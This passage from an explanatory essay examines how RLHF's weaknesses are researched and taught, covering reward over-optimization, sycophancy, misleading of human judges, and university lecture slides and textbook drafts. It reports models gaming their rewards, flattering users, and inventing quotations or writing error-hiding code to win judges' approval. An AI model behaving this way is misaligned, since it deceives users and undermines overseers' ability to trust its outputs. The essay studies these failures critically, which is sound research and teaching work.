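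Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by replacing the people with a reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the researchers treated its scores as the truth. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of its choices to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really improving.

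One of their two methods was best-of-*n* sampling. The language model writes *n* answers to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The language model itself never changes, but a larger *n* means heavier selection. The gold score followed this curve:

$$
R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)
$$

Here *R* is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary answers. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* is about 0.8 with 4 answers per prompt and about 2.4 with 1,000. The researchers fitted α and β for each reward model. α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors lower it again.

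With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5, falls to 1.6 at *d* = 8 and returns to zero at *d* = 10, where the answers are no better than they were before optimization. Beyond that they are worse. These values keep the arithmetic simple but are unrealistic, since reaching *d* = 5 with best-of-*n* would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. The researchers chose their curve using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then found that it still fit at 60,000 (*d* ≈ 3.2).

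With reinforcement learning, the formula was slightly different, *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*), but the gold score again rose and then fell, while the proxy score mostly kept climbing. A developer without a gold model sees only the proxy score and would conclude that training was going well.

Gao and colleagues' favoured explanation for the fall is that optimization pushes answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage, though a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. They also estimated that collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model during optimization would help, but they did not test this.

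They tested the KL penalty, the usual safeguard, and found that it worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with the penalty as without it. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

The problem has persisted since that experiment with GPT-3 models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that it also affects DPO, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their new formula accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, but they still describe performance levelling off or getting worse after too much optimization. Researchers can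 now predict the curve better in experiments that have a gold model, but a company training on real people's choices has no such model to check against.

### Sycophancy

A gold model that stands in for raters also cannot detect the raters' own mistakes, as Gao and colleagues acknowledged. Raters might, for example, reward agreement over accuracy. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra raised this worry in 2021. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues showed that chat models echo the views of users who describe themselves, though neither they nor Cotra established that the raters were responsible.

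Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause of sycophancy. They first found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers. The researchers then took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published preference data and had GPT-4 record how each pair differed on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They used these features to estimate what made raters prefer an answer.

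Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, although no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters also rewarded truthfulness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic had told them "lying isn't helpful", so they favored agreement despite an instruction to reward honesty.

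The team also took 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The model scored a convincing answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison favored the sycophantic answers, because the corrections came with no explanation and the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained the error, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who compared the same kinds of answers also usually preferred the true one, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

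Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Sharma and colleagues therefore wrote that human preferences were "likely" responsible "in part". A lecturer who summarizes this as "RLHF causes sycophancy" drops those qualifications, as Fleck described.

On 25 April 2025 the problem reached ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a statement from 29 April, the company promised to change its training and build in more safeguards for honesty, and said the cause was that it had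 focused too much on short-term feedback. Its training signals included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

This differed somewhat from the method in the InstructGPT paper, where hired raters judge answers to other people's questions. A user who presses thumbs-up may be rewarding the model for flattering them, so the incentive to please is more direct. Outsiders also have only OpenAI's account of the cause. Even so, from May 2025 lecturers could cite a well-known case of a company withdrawing a model because it had learned to please people too much.

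Researchers have since questioned how much preference training is to blame for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training, and ran three sycophancy tests on each copy. The table gives the scores, in per cent, after instruction tuning and then after preference training. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

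| Behaviour tested | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Takes the user's side on matters of opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by about 4 points on average, and most of the sycophancy was there beforehand. But all three of OLMo's scores rose, so the effect may depend on the particular data or recipe. The study also provides little evidence about RLHF with a reward model, because SmolLM3's developers used a method called APO for this stage and the others used DPO.

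The tests are imperfect. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) audits SycEval, the source of the test in the table's top row, and notes that SycEval varies the timing and strength of the user's objection at the same time. The paper also cites evidence that scores change substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues re-examined raters' preferences using a stricter definition of sycophancy. They counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or qualification, since agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, with the rest tied. This gap of about 11 points was the largest of their three datasets, and the smallest was 1.5 points. The gap was often largest where the user deserved agreement. Raters do lean towards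 agreeable answers, but often for good reasons. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to reward agreement whether or not it is deserved.

Current assistants differ a great deal in how far their answers move with the user's opinion. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured this in 18 models, using prompts about 349 factual claims in which the imagined user sounded anywhere from sceptical to convinced. A score of 20 means that the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's, measured in log-odds. Among the flagship models of August 2026, scores in conversation ranged from about 0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. If a model with a score of 28 gave a claim a 50% chance of being true when a neutral user asked, it would give about 65% when the user sounded 90% sure.

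Every model did worse when the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true, such as writing something based on it. The flagship models then scored from 17 to 70, with Claude Fable 5's score rising to 19. Developers can evidently bring sycophancy in conversation close to zero, at least on this measure, but the same model may go along with a false premise when a user gives it a task.

Sycophancy may harm users less than many researchers expect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices about investments, charitable giving and other matters. The chatbot favoured arguments for what each person was already inclined to do, yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after talking to it. More than 80% of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted the reverse. A deliberately more sycophantic version brought people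 together less, and participants found it less useful. The researchers also tested 102 other models and saw no trend towards more sycophancy over time. The participants' tasks were mostly standard economic decisions, which are very different from the anger and doubt that OpenAI described.

### Wrong answers that look right

A model can gain a rater's approval by hiding its mistakes as well as by agreeing with the rater. Researchers had already seen this in simulation while working on the 2017 version of RLHF. A robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that people watching the screen thought the hand had grasped it.

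Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether language models learn to mislead the people who judge their text. In one task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students as judges, allowing them three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. The researchers compared outputs from before and after RLHF without telling the judges which was which.

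RLHF raised the judges' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but the answers became barely more correct. The judges also missed more errors. They accepted 41% of wrong answers about stories before training with a reward model built for the task, and 65% afterwards. For wrong programs, the figure rose from 30% to 48%. The trained model invented more plausible quotations and statistics to support its answers. Some of its faulty programs passed every test the judges wrote and were also harder to read.

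*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, cast doubt on these results. They examined the code and report that it cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model never saw the story. Under those conditions, the model could still learn to sound right even though it had no reliable way to learn to answer correctly. Wen, the original paper's first author, told them that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help.

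They then reran one of the two story experiments with the full text, a newer language model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. It did not return when they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, although accuracy dropped sharply. The shortened stories therefore can't fully explain the original effect, which seems to depend on several details of the set-up. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or retrain a model on the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problems.

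Wen's judges did accept more wrong answers after RLHF, so the method can have this effect, but the size of the increase shouldn't be taken as typical of a well-built system. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, but dispute how often models do so in practice. A lecturer who quotes the 24-point rise without mentioning their criticism would be treating this study the way psychology textbooks treated Zimbardo's.

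### Which problems better RLHF could fix

By July 2023, Casper and colleagues had collected 23 problems with RLHF in one survey. They label 13 of them tractable, meaning developers could deal with them by doing RLHF better, and 10 fundamental, meaning overcoming them would take a method that is no longer RLHF. The table lists some of these problems.

| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
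| Collecting feedback | Raters make careless mistakes | Raters judge difficult work badly, and models can mislead them |
| Training the reward model | Testing a reward model is hard and expensive | One reward function cannot represent a diverse society, and optimizing an imperfect one leads to reward hacking |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's answers become less varied | The model can fail in new situations even if every reward in training was correct |

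Students could easily misread the labels "tractable" and "fundamental". A tractable problem may still be unsolved, because the label only means that it could be solved within RLHF. Developers can often reduce a fundamental problem, and Casper and colleagues recommend using other safety measures to cover what remains. In Gao's curves, for example, a larger reward model reduced over-optimization without removing it.

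The survey describes its dividing line as "soft", and the line also depends on what counts as RLHF. If a developer trains a separate reward model for each group of raters, some people would call that a better form of RLHF and others a different method. Either way, the disagreement between the groups of raters would remain, because somebody would still have to decide which reward model to use for a given answer.

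Casper and colleagues' classification makes sycophancy partly a tractable problem and partly a fundamental one. They discuss raters' biases, and models that pander to them, as tractable because a company can choose and instruct its raters differently. They list models misleading raters as fundamental because RLHF rewards whatever people approve of, whether or not it is good for them. They also wrote that the extent to which RLHF causes sycophancy "remains unclear", and the 2026 studies have not settled that question.

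From the summer of 2023, a lecturer could teach these problems from a single survey. It covered rater disagreement, reward hacking and sycophancy, explained how each could arise, and stated that RLHF "does not solve the fundamental challenges of developing human-aligned AI".

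## A Stanford lecture and the courses that reuse its slides

Stanford's CS224N, *Natural Language Processing with Deep Learning*, is a broad introduction to programs that work with human language. Of its 19 classes in winter 2026, the one on 29 January covered post-training. The slides for that class derive from a lecture that Jesse Mu, then a PhD student, gave in the course in 2023. Lecturers in at least four other courses have used CS224N slides on this topic and credited the source, so it is possible to trace what happened to particular warnings as teachers copied and updated the slides.

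The 2026 slides, *Post-training* by Diyi Yang, begin with a timetable. Yang set aside 15 minutes for instruction tuning, 20 for RLHF, 5 for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, 5 for the limitations of reinforcement learning and reward models, 25 for DPO, and 5 for where preference data comes from. The limitations got about 7% of the planned time, and DPO got a third.

Five minutes is short, but Yang had only 75 minutes to explain how a model that continues text becomes something like ChatGPT. The slides assume no background in reinforcement learning and refer students who want a full treatment to another course, CS234. Stanford's page for the course also lists later classes on the social impacts and risks of language technology and on open questions, and either could have covered the subject again.

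### Disagreement as "Problem 2"

Yang explains RLHF with a news report about a small earthquake in San Francisco. An imaginary judge gives 8.0 to a summary that mentions minor damage and no injuries, and 1.2 to one about the Bay Area's weather. After showing how to train a model to earn high scores, Yang introduces two problems. The first is that keeping people in the loop is expensive, and the solution is to train a reward model. The second is that "human judgments are noisy and miscalibrated". As an example, Yang asks whether a third summary, which reports massive damage, deserves 4.1, 6.6 or 3.2. The solution is to have people compare summaries instead of rating them one at a time, which "can be more reliable".

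Comparisons solve part of the problem. Suppose two raters both prefer summary A to summary B. One rates them 8 and 6, and the other, who is stricter, rates them 5 and 3. Their ratings differ, although their comparisons match. But if one rater prefers A because it is short and the other prefers B because it has more detail, they will disagree under either method. The agreement rates that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022, about 73% and 63%, came from comparisons, so they measure the disagreement that remains after a company adopts the solution on Yang's slide.

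In the recorded 2023 lecture *Prompting, Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, while the same slides were on the screen, a student asked Mu what happens if some people think the third summary is better than the first. Mu answered that people will disagree, so there is "no ground truth" unless developers perhaps ask a group of people. Mu hoped that with enough data "this kind of noise washes out", but added that it was "certainly an issue".

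More data averages out careless mistakes, but where raters want different things, it only gives a more precise estimate of how they split. If 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on unlimited data will score A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy then multiplies the odds of A against B by about 58. If the two answers started out equally likely, the model would choose B, which 40% of raters prefer, less than 2% of the time.

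A minute later Mu explained a graph of how well reward models predict people's choices. Mu said that even a group of five people does not predict them perfectly "because humans have different preferences". In the caption on the corresponding slide, Yang wrote only that a large enough reward model approaches the performance of a single human. The 2023 slides therefore omit Mu's clearest statement about rater disagreement, and the 2026 slides may also omit relevant remarks from the lecture.

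### The five minutes on limitations

Yang's limitations section is one slide whose text appears in three steps. The first step lists two points, that human preferences are unreliable and that reward hacking is a common problem in reinforcement learning. It links to an OpenAI article about a boat-racing game. As Mu told the story in 2023, OpenAI trained an agent to maximize the game's score, and the agent found that it could keep collecting turbo boosts in the middle of the course. It went round in circles, crashing and on fire, and got an enormous score but was never going to finish the race.

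The second step applies the idea to chatbots. Training rewards them for answers that "seem authoritative and helpful, regardless of truth", and Yang adds that this can lead them to make up facts. This mechanism is real and close to what Wen and colleagues later tested with human judges. The links given as examples are weaker evidence. They lead to news stories and an online discussion from February 2023, including a report of an error by Google's Bard chatbot. Language models also make up facts without RLHF, so these stories can't show that reward hacking was the cause. They were topical when Mu used them, but by 2026 they were almost three years old, and researchers had published much more direct evidence.

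In the third step, Yang warns that models of human preferences are "even more unreliable" than the preferences themselves. The slide shows the reward formula with its KL penalty and a graph of over-optimization from OpenAI's 2020 work on summarization. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall more precisely in 2022, but they used a gold model's scores. The OpenAI graph shows the approval of actual people, so it is arguably better for beginners.

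Yang then turned to DPO. The slide that leads into it gives separate reasons for wanting a new method, namely that reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, is slow and is sensitive to its settings. But DPO learns from the same human choices, so it inherits their flaws, and it is also prone to over-optimization. Yang never writes that DPO fixes reward hacking, but a student could get that impression, because the lecture had earlier listed the limitations of instruction tuning and then presented RLHF as the answer. The DPO part ends with the statement that almost all developers of open models now use it, "and it works well!" This progression is close to the straight-line history that Kuhn found in science textbooks.

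The last five minutes contain criticism that Mu's slides did not have. Yang writes that RLHF labels often come from "overseas, low-wage workers" and that developers need to be careful about annotators' biases creeping into language models. The next slide is about a reward model, Starling 7B, and a chatbot that answers "Where are you from?" with the name of a country. No country is a better answer than another, so if Starling scores them differently, it has learned a preference that its developers presumably did not intend. These slides raise the question of whose preferences a company collects, but their text doesn't mention that those people may want incompatible things.

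On the second-to-last slide, Yang calls RLHF "a very underexplored and fast-moving area" and warns that many limitations of large language models, such as hallucination, "may not be solvable with RLHF". This is the clearest sign in the deck that any questions are still open, but it is quite general. A student would learn that research is left to do, but not that nobody knows how to rule out reward hacking.

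### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Mu spent about six minutes on the weaknesses of RLHF, so the time given to them hardly changed in three years. Five of the six points on Mu's limitations slide appear word for word in the 2026 deck. The missing one is "There is a real concern of AI mis(alignment)!", which accompanied a tweet by the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang. As Mu summarized it for the class, Liang argued that RLHF is the main tool for alignment, but reward hacking is common and people supervise rewards badly, so the likely result is AI agents that seem to do the right thing but are wrong in subtle ways.

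Mu's deck also repeated a growing list of each method's advantages and drawbacks between the parts of the lecture. By the end, the entry for RLHF included the line "Human preferences are fallible; models of human preferences even more so". Yang's deck repeats its lecture plan in the same way but leaves out the drawbacks, so the limitations appear only once.

Most of what came in between 2023 and 2026 concerns methods:

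- the central formula of PPO, which Mu had left out as too detailed
- DPO, and a newer reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO
- a comparison in which best-of-*n* sampling did well against PPO
- the finding that RLHF makes answers longer and fuller of lists

The slides about labelers and their biases are the main added criticism. Mu had mentioned labelers only in passing, to show how much data RLHF needs.

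Mu gave the strongest warnings aloud. After the boat race, Mu imagined someone objecting that OpenAI had simply picked a bad reward, and replied that it was "even more naive" to think a single number could capture all of human preferences. Mu also repeated a joke that prompting is the worst way to align an AI, instruction tuning the second worst and RLHF the third worst. Mu called AI feedback, in which a language model judges answers in place of people, exciting but said that all the earlier problems get "compounded like 40,000 times". Yang's slides list AI feedback as a way to reduce the need for human data. Their text doesn't mention these doubts, but neither did the slide text from 2023.

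The most obvious gap in the 2026 deck is that its text never uses the word "sycophancy", even though OpenAI had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o for flattering its users nine months earlier. Yang may have covered the topic in a picture or aloud. The opening lecture, *Introduction and the History of NLP* by Yang and Choi (2026), indicates that classes are recorded, but Stanford's course page links to public recordings only up to spring 2024. Yang knows the subject, since undated notes from Yang's one-session introduction to generative AI list sycophancy as a topic. The evidence shows only that students who revised from the text of the slides would not have come across the word.

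### What other courses kept

A lecturer who borrows a slide deck gets the bullet points but not the remarks that went with them. The University of Southern California's machine learning course reused almost all of Mu's deck. The slides for its class of 6 October 2023, *CSCI567 Machine Learning* (2023), list Dani Yogatama as the professor and credit the deck to Mu, who by then worked at Anthropic. They include all six limitations, the running list of drawbacks, and a slide headed "Recap of Lecture 10", which refers to a lecture at Stanford.

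Yang had also adapted the 2023 slides for CS329X, a narrower Stanford course on human-centred language technology. One of Yang's decks, *Learning from Human Feedback*, keeps the slide on noisy judgments and the points about reward hacking and made-up facts, but its limitations section leaves out over-optimization. Yang then asks "What else could go wrong in this process?" and raises questions missing from Mu's slides, including who gives the feedback, whose values it represents and how culture affects it. Another of Yang's CS329X decks, *The Ultimate Crash into LLMs & RLHF + DPO*, includes discussion questions about whether universal values exist or whether training should represent different perspectives equally. Students also voted on whether annotators in developing countries should earn more. These slides come closer than anything in CS224N to treating disagreement among raters as a difference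 in values.

Michael Miller Yoder taught RLHF in a language technology course at the University of Pittsburgh on 25 March 2026. *Post-training LLMs* by Yoder (2026) marks many slides as adapted from Mu. Its single slide on limitations covers unreliable preferences, reward hacking and made-up facts, but not over-optimization. It also omits the slide on noisy judgments, so students learn that annotators rank answers but not why they rank rather than rate them. Yoder uses "model alignment" as another name for post-training, and describes its purpose as aligning models with "human preferences (what we want them to do)". This equates what people prefer with what they want, but the people in Sharma and colleagues' data wanted accurate answers and still sometimes preferred agreeable ones. Yoder's course also addressed harms in a separate April class, *Social factors, bias and ethics in NLP* (2026).

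The most thorough update is in CS224R, Stanford's course on deep reinforcement learning. Guest lecturer Archit Sharma (not the Sharma who led the 2023 sycophancy study) keeps all six of Mu's points in his deck, *RL for LLMs*. Beside the point about misalignment, he links to OpenAI's April 2025 statement on sycophancy in GPT-4o, which gives the old slide a current and much more relevant example. But copied text is easy to overlook, and the deck still includes the line "by the next lecture (2024) these slides may look completely different!", which was at least a year out of date.

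Sharma reorganized the material for *The Post-Training Frontier* (2026), which now says that models can become "overly sycophantic" and pairs each group of problems with a possible remedy, as Yang did for noisy judgments. For unreliable reward models, Sharma recommends verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Sharma describes such problems as "not easy to hack" but concedes that "not everything can be made verifiable". For behaviour that is hard to control, such as sycophancy, Sharma suggests AI feedback, but phrases this as a question. The text no longer includes the points about made-up facts and misalignment.

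Written notes on that lecture, *Appendix A. Guest Lecture* by Shurui Liu, go further than the slides. Liu explains sycophancy as learning to agree with the user, or to be polite, at the expense of truthfulness. Liu also warns that AI feedback inherits the limits of the model that provides it. Mu had made a similar point aloud, in stronger terms, three years earlier.

| Course | Slides by | Noisy ratings, solved by comparisons | Reward hacking | Over-optimization as a limitation | Other concerns |
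|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS224N, 2023 | Mu | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misalignment |
| CS329X, undated | Yang | Yes | Yes | No | Whose values count |
| CS224R, earlier deck | Sharma | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misalignment, sycophancy |
| CS224N, 2026 | Yang | Yes | Yes | Yes | Labelers' pay and biases |
| CS224R, 2026 | Sharma | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sycophancy, balancing several aims |
| Pittsburgh CS 1671, 2026 | Yoder | No | Yes | No | None on these slides |

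Reward hacking is in every deck, but over-optimization is the point that teachers cut. Without that point, the KL penalty is hard to understand. Mu told students that the penalty discourages gibberish, and Yang adds in the CS329X slides that a model might otherwise produce it "to fool the reward model". Yoder tells students to "try to not stray too far" from the original model, but doesn't explain in the slides what would go wrong if the new model did.

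Some of the CS224R material instead overstates how well the KL penalty works. Stanford's *CS224R Default Project Guidelines* tell students that the reward model is "erroneous" and that the KL constraint is there "to prevent exploitation". Liu likewise writes that the penalty "prevents" the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model. This is a fair statement of the penalty's purpose but too strong a claim about its results, since it worked no better than early stopping in Gao and colleagues' tests.

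This search finds only copies that name their source, so lecturers who borrow slides without credit, or who learned the subject from the public video, would not show up. Mu's is also not the only CS224N lecture that other courses reuse. Emma Brunskill's *Policy Gradients and Imitation learning* (2026), from her winter 2026 reinforcement learning course, CS234, uses slides from a different CS224N lecture, by Tatsu Hashimoto.

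### Whether students see a reward being exploited

None of these courses is known to have an exercise in which students watch a reward go up while the answers get worse. CS224N had four assignments, worth 48% of the grade, and a final project worth 49%. Stanford's course page gives the dates of the assignments but not their topics, so one of them could include such an exercise. The default project was to build a small version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, before it used RLHF on its assistants. Students could choose their own project instead, and some may have chosen reward hacking.

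The reading list for the post-training class has the same emphasis as the slides. Its five items include OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, the paper that introduced DPO and two studies of instruction tuning. None is mainly about the problems of RLHF, although Casper and colleagues' survey of those problems had been available for two and a half years.

At Pittsburgh, students went straight from Yoder's slides to fine-tuning GPT-2 on Shakespeare in a coding activity. The next homework was on instruction tuning. Both exercises teach useful skills, but neither involves a reward model, so neither can show students how a language model exploits one.

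An assignment for Stanford's *CS 234* comes closer. Students implement and compare several ways to learn from demonstrations and preferences, and they explain in a few sentences why designing a reward is usually hard and what the risks are. The written question counts as a question about meaning by the standard of Kaiser's physics problems, but a student could answer it by remembering the boat race. The CS224R project could more easily go further. Its students already fine-tune a model with a KL constraint, so they could weaken the constraint and check whether people, or a stronger model, still prefer the results.

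Mu asked the class what might be wrong with RLHF, and one student wondered whether the language model and the reward model could "over-fit to each other". Mu replied that over-optimization was an issue, and showed the graph a few minutes later. That student had worked out the problem from the method, which students don't have to do when they read a bullet point, but the rest of the class only heard the answer.

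### The four questions

The answers below are for the text of the 2026 CS224N slides and the course's published description.

| Weakness | Named? | Mechanism explained? | Practised? | Presented as unsolved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking and over-optimization | Yes | Partly, through the boat race, chatbots that seem authoritative, and a graph | No known exercise | Only indirectly, since hallucination "may not be solvable with RLHF" |
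| Sycophancy | No | No | No known exercise | No |
| Rater disagreement | Partly, as noise, unreliability and bias | Partly | No known exercise | The noise has a "solution", and the bias is a warning |

Mu's recorded lecture does better on the last question. Mu told the class that people disagree because their preferences differ, and that prompting, instruction tuning and RLHF all have "clear fundamental limitations". Some of this came up only because students asked. The 2026 slides cover a good deal for a single class in a broad course, and they do more than the psychology textbooks that described Zimbardo's experiment without mentioning any criticism. Their weakest point is that they omit sycophancy, which Sharma's CS224R slides cover in one line.

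## How the standard language-processing textbook teaches preference learning

Yang had only 75 minutes to teach post-training, so many omissions are excusable, but a textbook has more room. *Speech and Language Processing*, by Dan Jurafsky of Stanford and James H. Martin of the University of Colorado Boulder, is the best-known textbook in the field. They are rewriting it around language models and post free drafts online. In the draft of 24 August 2025 (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), section 9.3.4 is titled "Limitations of Preference-Based Learning" but contains no text.

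This blank may mean only that the chapter is unfinished. The section on PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm, contains only the words "coming soon", and the section on evaluating the trained models is empty too. The chapter's summary begins by describing a chapter about prompting, apparently a leftover from an older version. On the book's official page, Jurafsky and Martin answer the question of when they will finish with "Don't ask". Students can still learn from the empty heading that the method has limitations, whereas five of the psychology textbooks in Griggs's study mentioned no criticism of the Stanford prison experiment.

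### The parts they wrote first

By August 2025, Jurafsky and Martin had written about where preference data comes from, how to turn preferences into scores, how to train a reward model, the RLHF objective with its KL penalty, and DPO. They had not yet written about PPO, evaluation or limitations.

A 2026 course on large language models uses an undated copy of the chapter as a reading for its ninth lecture. The copy is probably from a later draft than the August 2025 version, because it corrects errors in the mathematics. It adds a missing logarithm to the penalty term in the last form of the RLHF objective and changes a comma to a minus sign in one equation for the reward model. It also has tidier prose and a new chapter number. The limitations section, now 10.3.4, is still empty, and the PPO section now reads "TBD".

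The authors probably began with what was easiest to fit into the book, so this order does not show that they thought limitations unimportant. Students have already learned logistic regression, a standard way of predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and the formula for preferences is the same one with new labels. DPO reuses that formula. PPO needs reinforcement learning ideas that are new to most of these students, and writing a section on limitations means reading a large and contentious literature. Even so, students who used these drafts were taught the material that was easier to write.

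The order has an odd effect on the treatment of DPO. Jurafsky and Martin list three advantages that it has over PPO:

- It does not need a separate reward model.
- It learns from existing comparisons, without the expense of generating new answers during training.
- It keeps two models in memory, while PPO needs four.

All three advantages are real, and all concern efficiency or convenience. The chapter lists no drawbacks, and it compares DPO with a method it has not yet explained.

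They also write that DPO's training makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. That is the intention, but the formula only rewards an increase in the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's. Suppose training cuts the preferred answer's probability by a fifth and the rejected answer's by four fifths. The ratio is then four times what it was, so the DPO loss improves, although the model has become less likely to give the answer that people chose. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which the raters may never have seen.

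### How a divided group becomes a single score

The chapter's derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula is clear, and more complete than anything in the Stanford slides. Jurafsky and Martin start by assuming that a person who compares two answers implicitly gives each one a score, *z*, and prefers the one with the higher score. They then take the gap between the scores to be the logarithm of the odds. If *P* is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B,

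$$
z_A - z_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}
$$

Exponentiating both sides and solving for *P* gives

$$
P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_A - z_B)}}
$$

A 60–40 split gives a gap of about 0.41 in favour of A, and an even split gives zero.

Nobody can observe the scores, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. For each comparison, the training penalty is −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability that the reward model gives to the choice the rater actually made. With 100 comparisons of the same two answers, 60 of them in favour of A, the total penalty is

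$$
-60 \ln P - 40 \ln (1-P)
$$

This is smallest when *P* is 0.6, so a well-trained reward model will again put A about 0.41 above B.

The 60–40 split could come from two very different groups of raters. Suppose A is a short answer and B a detailed one. In the first group, nobody feels strongly, and each rater would pick A 60% of the time. In the second, 60 of the 100 raters always want the short answer and the other 40 always want the detailed one. Both groups produce the same split on average. The penalty depends only on how many times each answer was chosen, so the reward model learns the same gap from both groups, and that gap doesn't show whether the raters disagreed.

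The agreement rate would not distinguish the groups either, since it is about 52% in both (0.6² + 0.4²). The developer would have to show the same person the same pair twice to tell the groups apart. People in the first group would repeat their choice only 52% of the time, while people in the second would always repeat it. Recording who made each choice would also help, because someone who wants short answers to one question may want them to others. But each example in the chapter's training data includes only a prompt, a winner and a loser, not the rater's identity.

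If the model always gives the short answer, nobody in the first group will mind much, but 40 people in the second will get an answer they firmly dislike every time. The later training step makes the model more likely to behave this way, and a smaller β strengthens the effect. Jurafsky and Martin give 0.1 to 0.01 as the typical range of β for DPO, which has the same ideal policy as RLHF. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises that policy's multiplier on the odds of A against B from about 58 to about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>, though real training never gets near the second figure.

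Jurafsky and Martin count it as a strength of the formula that small gaps give probabilities near 0.5, "reflecting either weak or no preference between the items". That is correct for one person, but the chapter could have warned that for a group, 0.5 can also mean that half the people strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B.

Despite the omission, the derivation follows standard practice. But another Stanford textbook for students, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, does cover the subject. Its *Conclusion* describes differences between people's preferences as one of the "practical challenges" of using such models, and it also mentions a classic puzzle about buses. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the town adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Bradley–Terry's extension to three options keeps the odds between car and red bus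 fixed, so it predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option. But the drivers will probably keep driving, and the bus passengers will split between the two buses.

### Forgetting, noise and the KL penalty

Jurafsky and Martin also give an incomplete reason for the KL penalty. They write that without it, a model trained to maximize reward using a fairly small amount of preference data will typically "forget everything it learned during pretraining." Forgetting is a real risk, but the penalty is also meant to discourage the model from exploiting errors in the reward model.

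The two risks need different checks. A developer worried only about forgetting could test whether the model still writes fluently and answers factual questions, and weaken the penalty if it passes. But a model that exploits its reward could pass the same tests. It might still have the information it needs about the toxin in leftover rice, but tell the user to fry the rice anyway because raters liked friendly answers.

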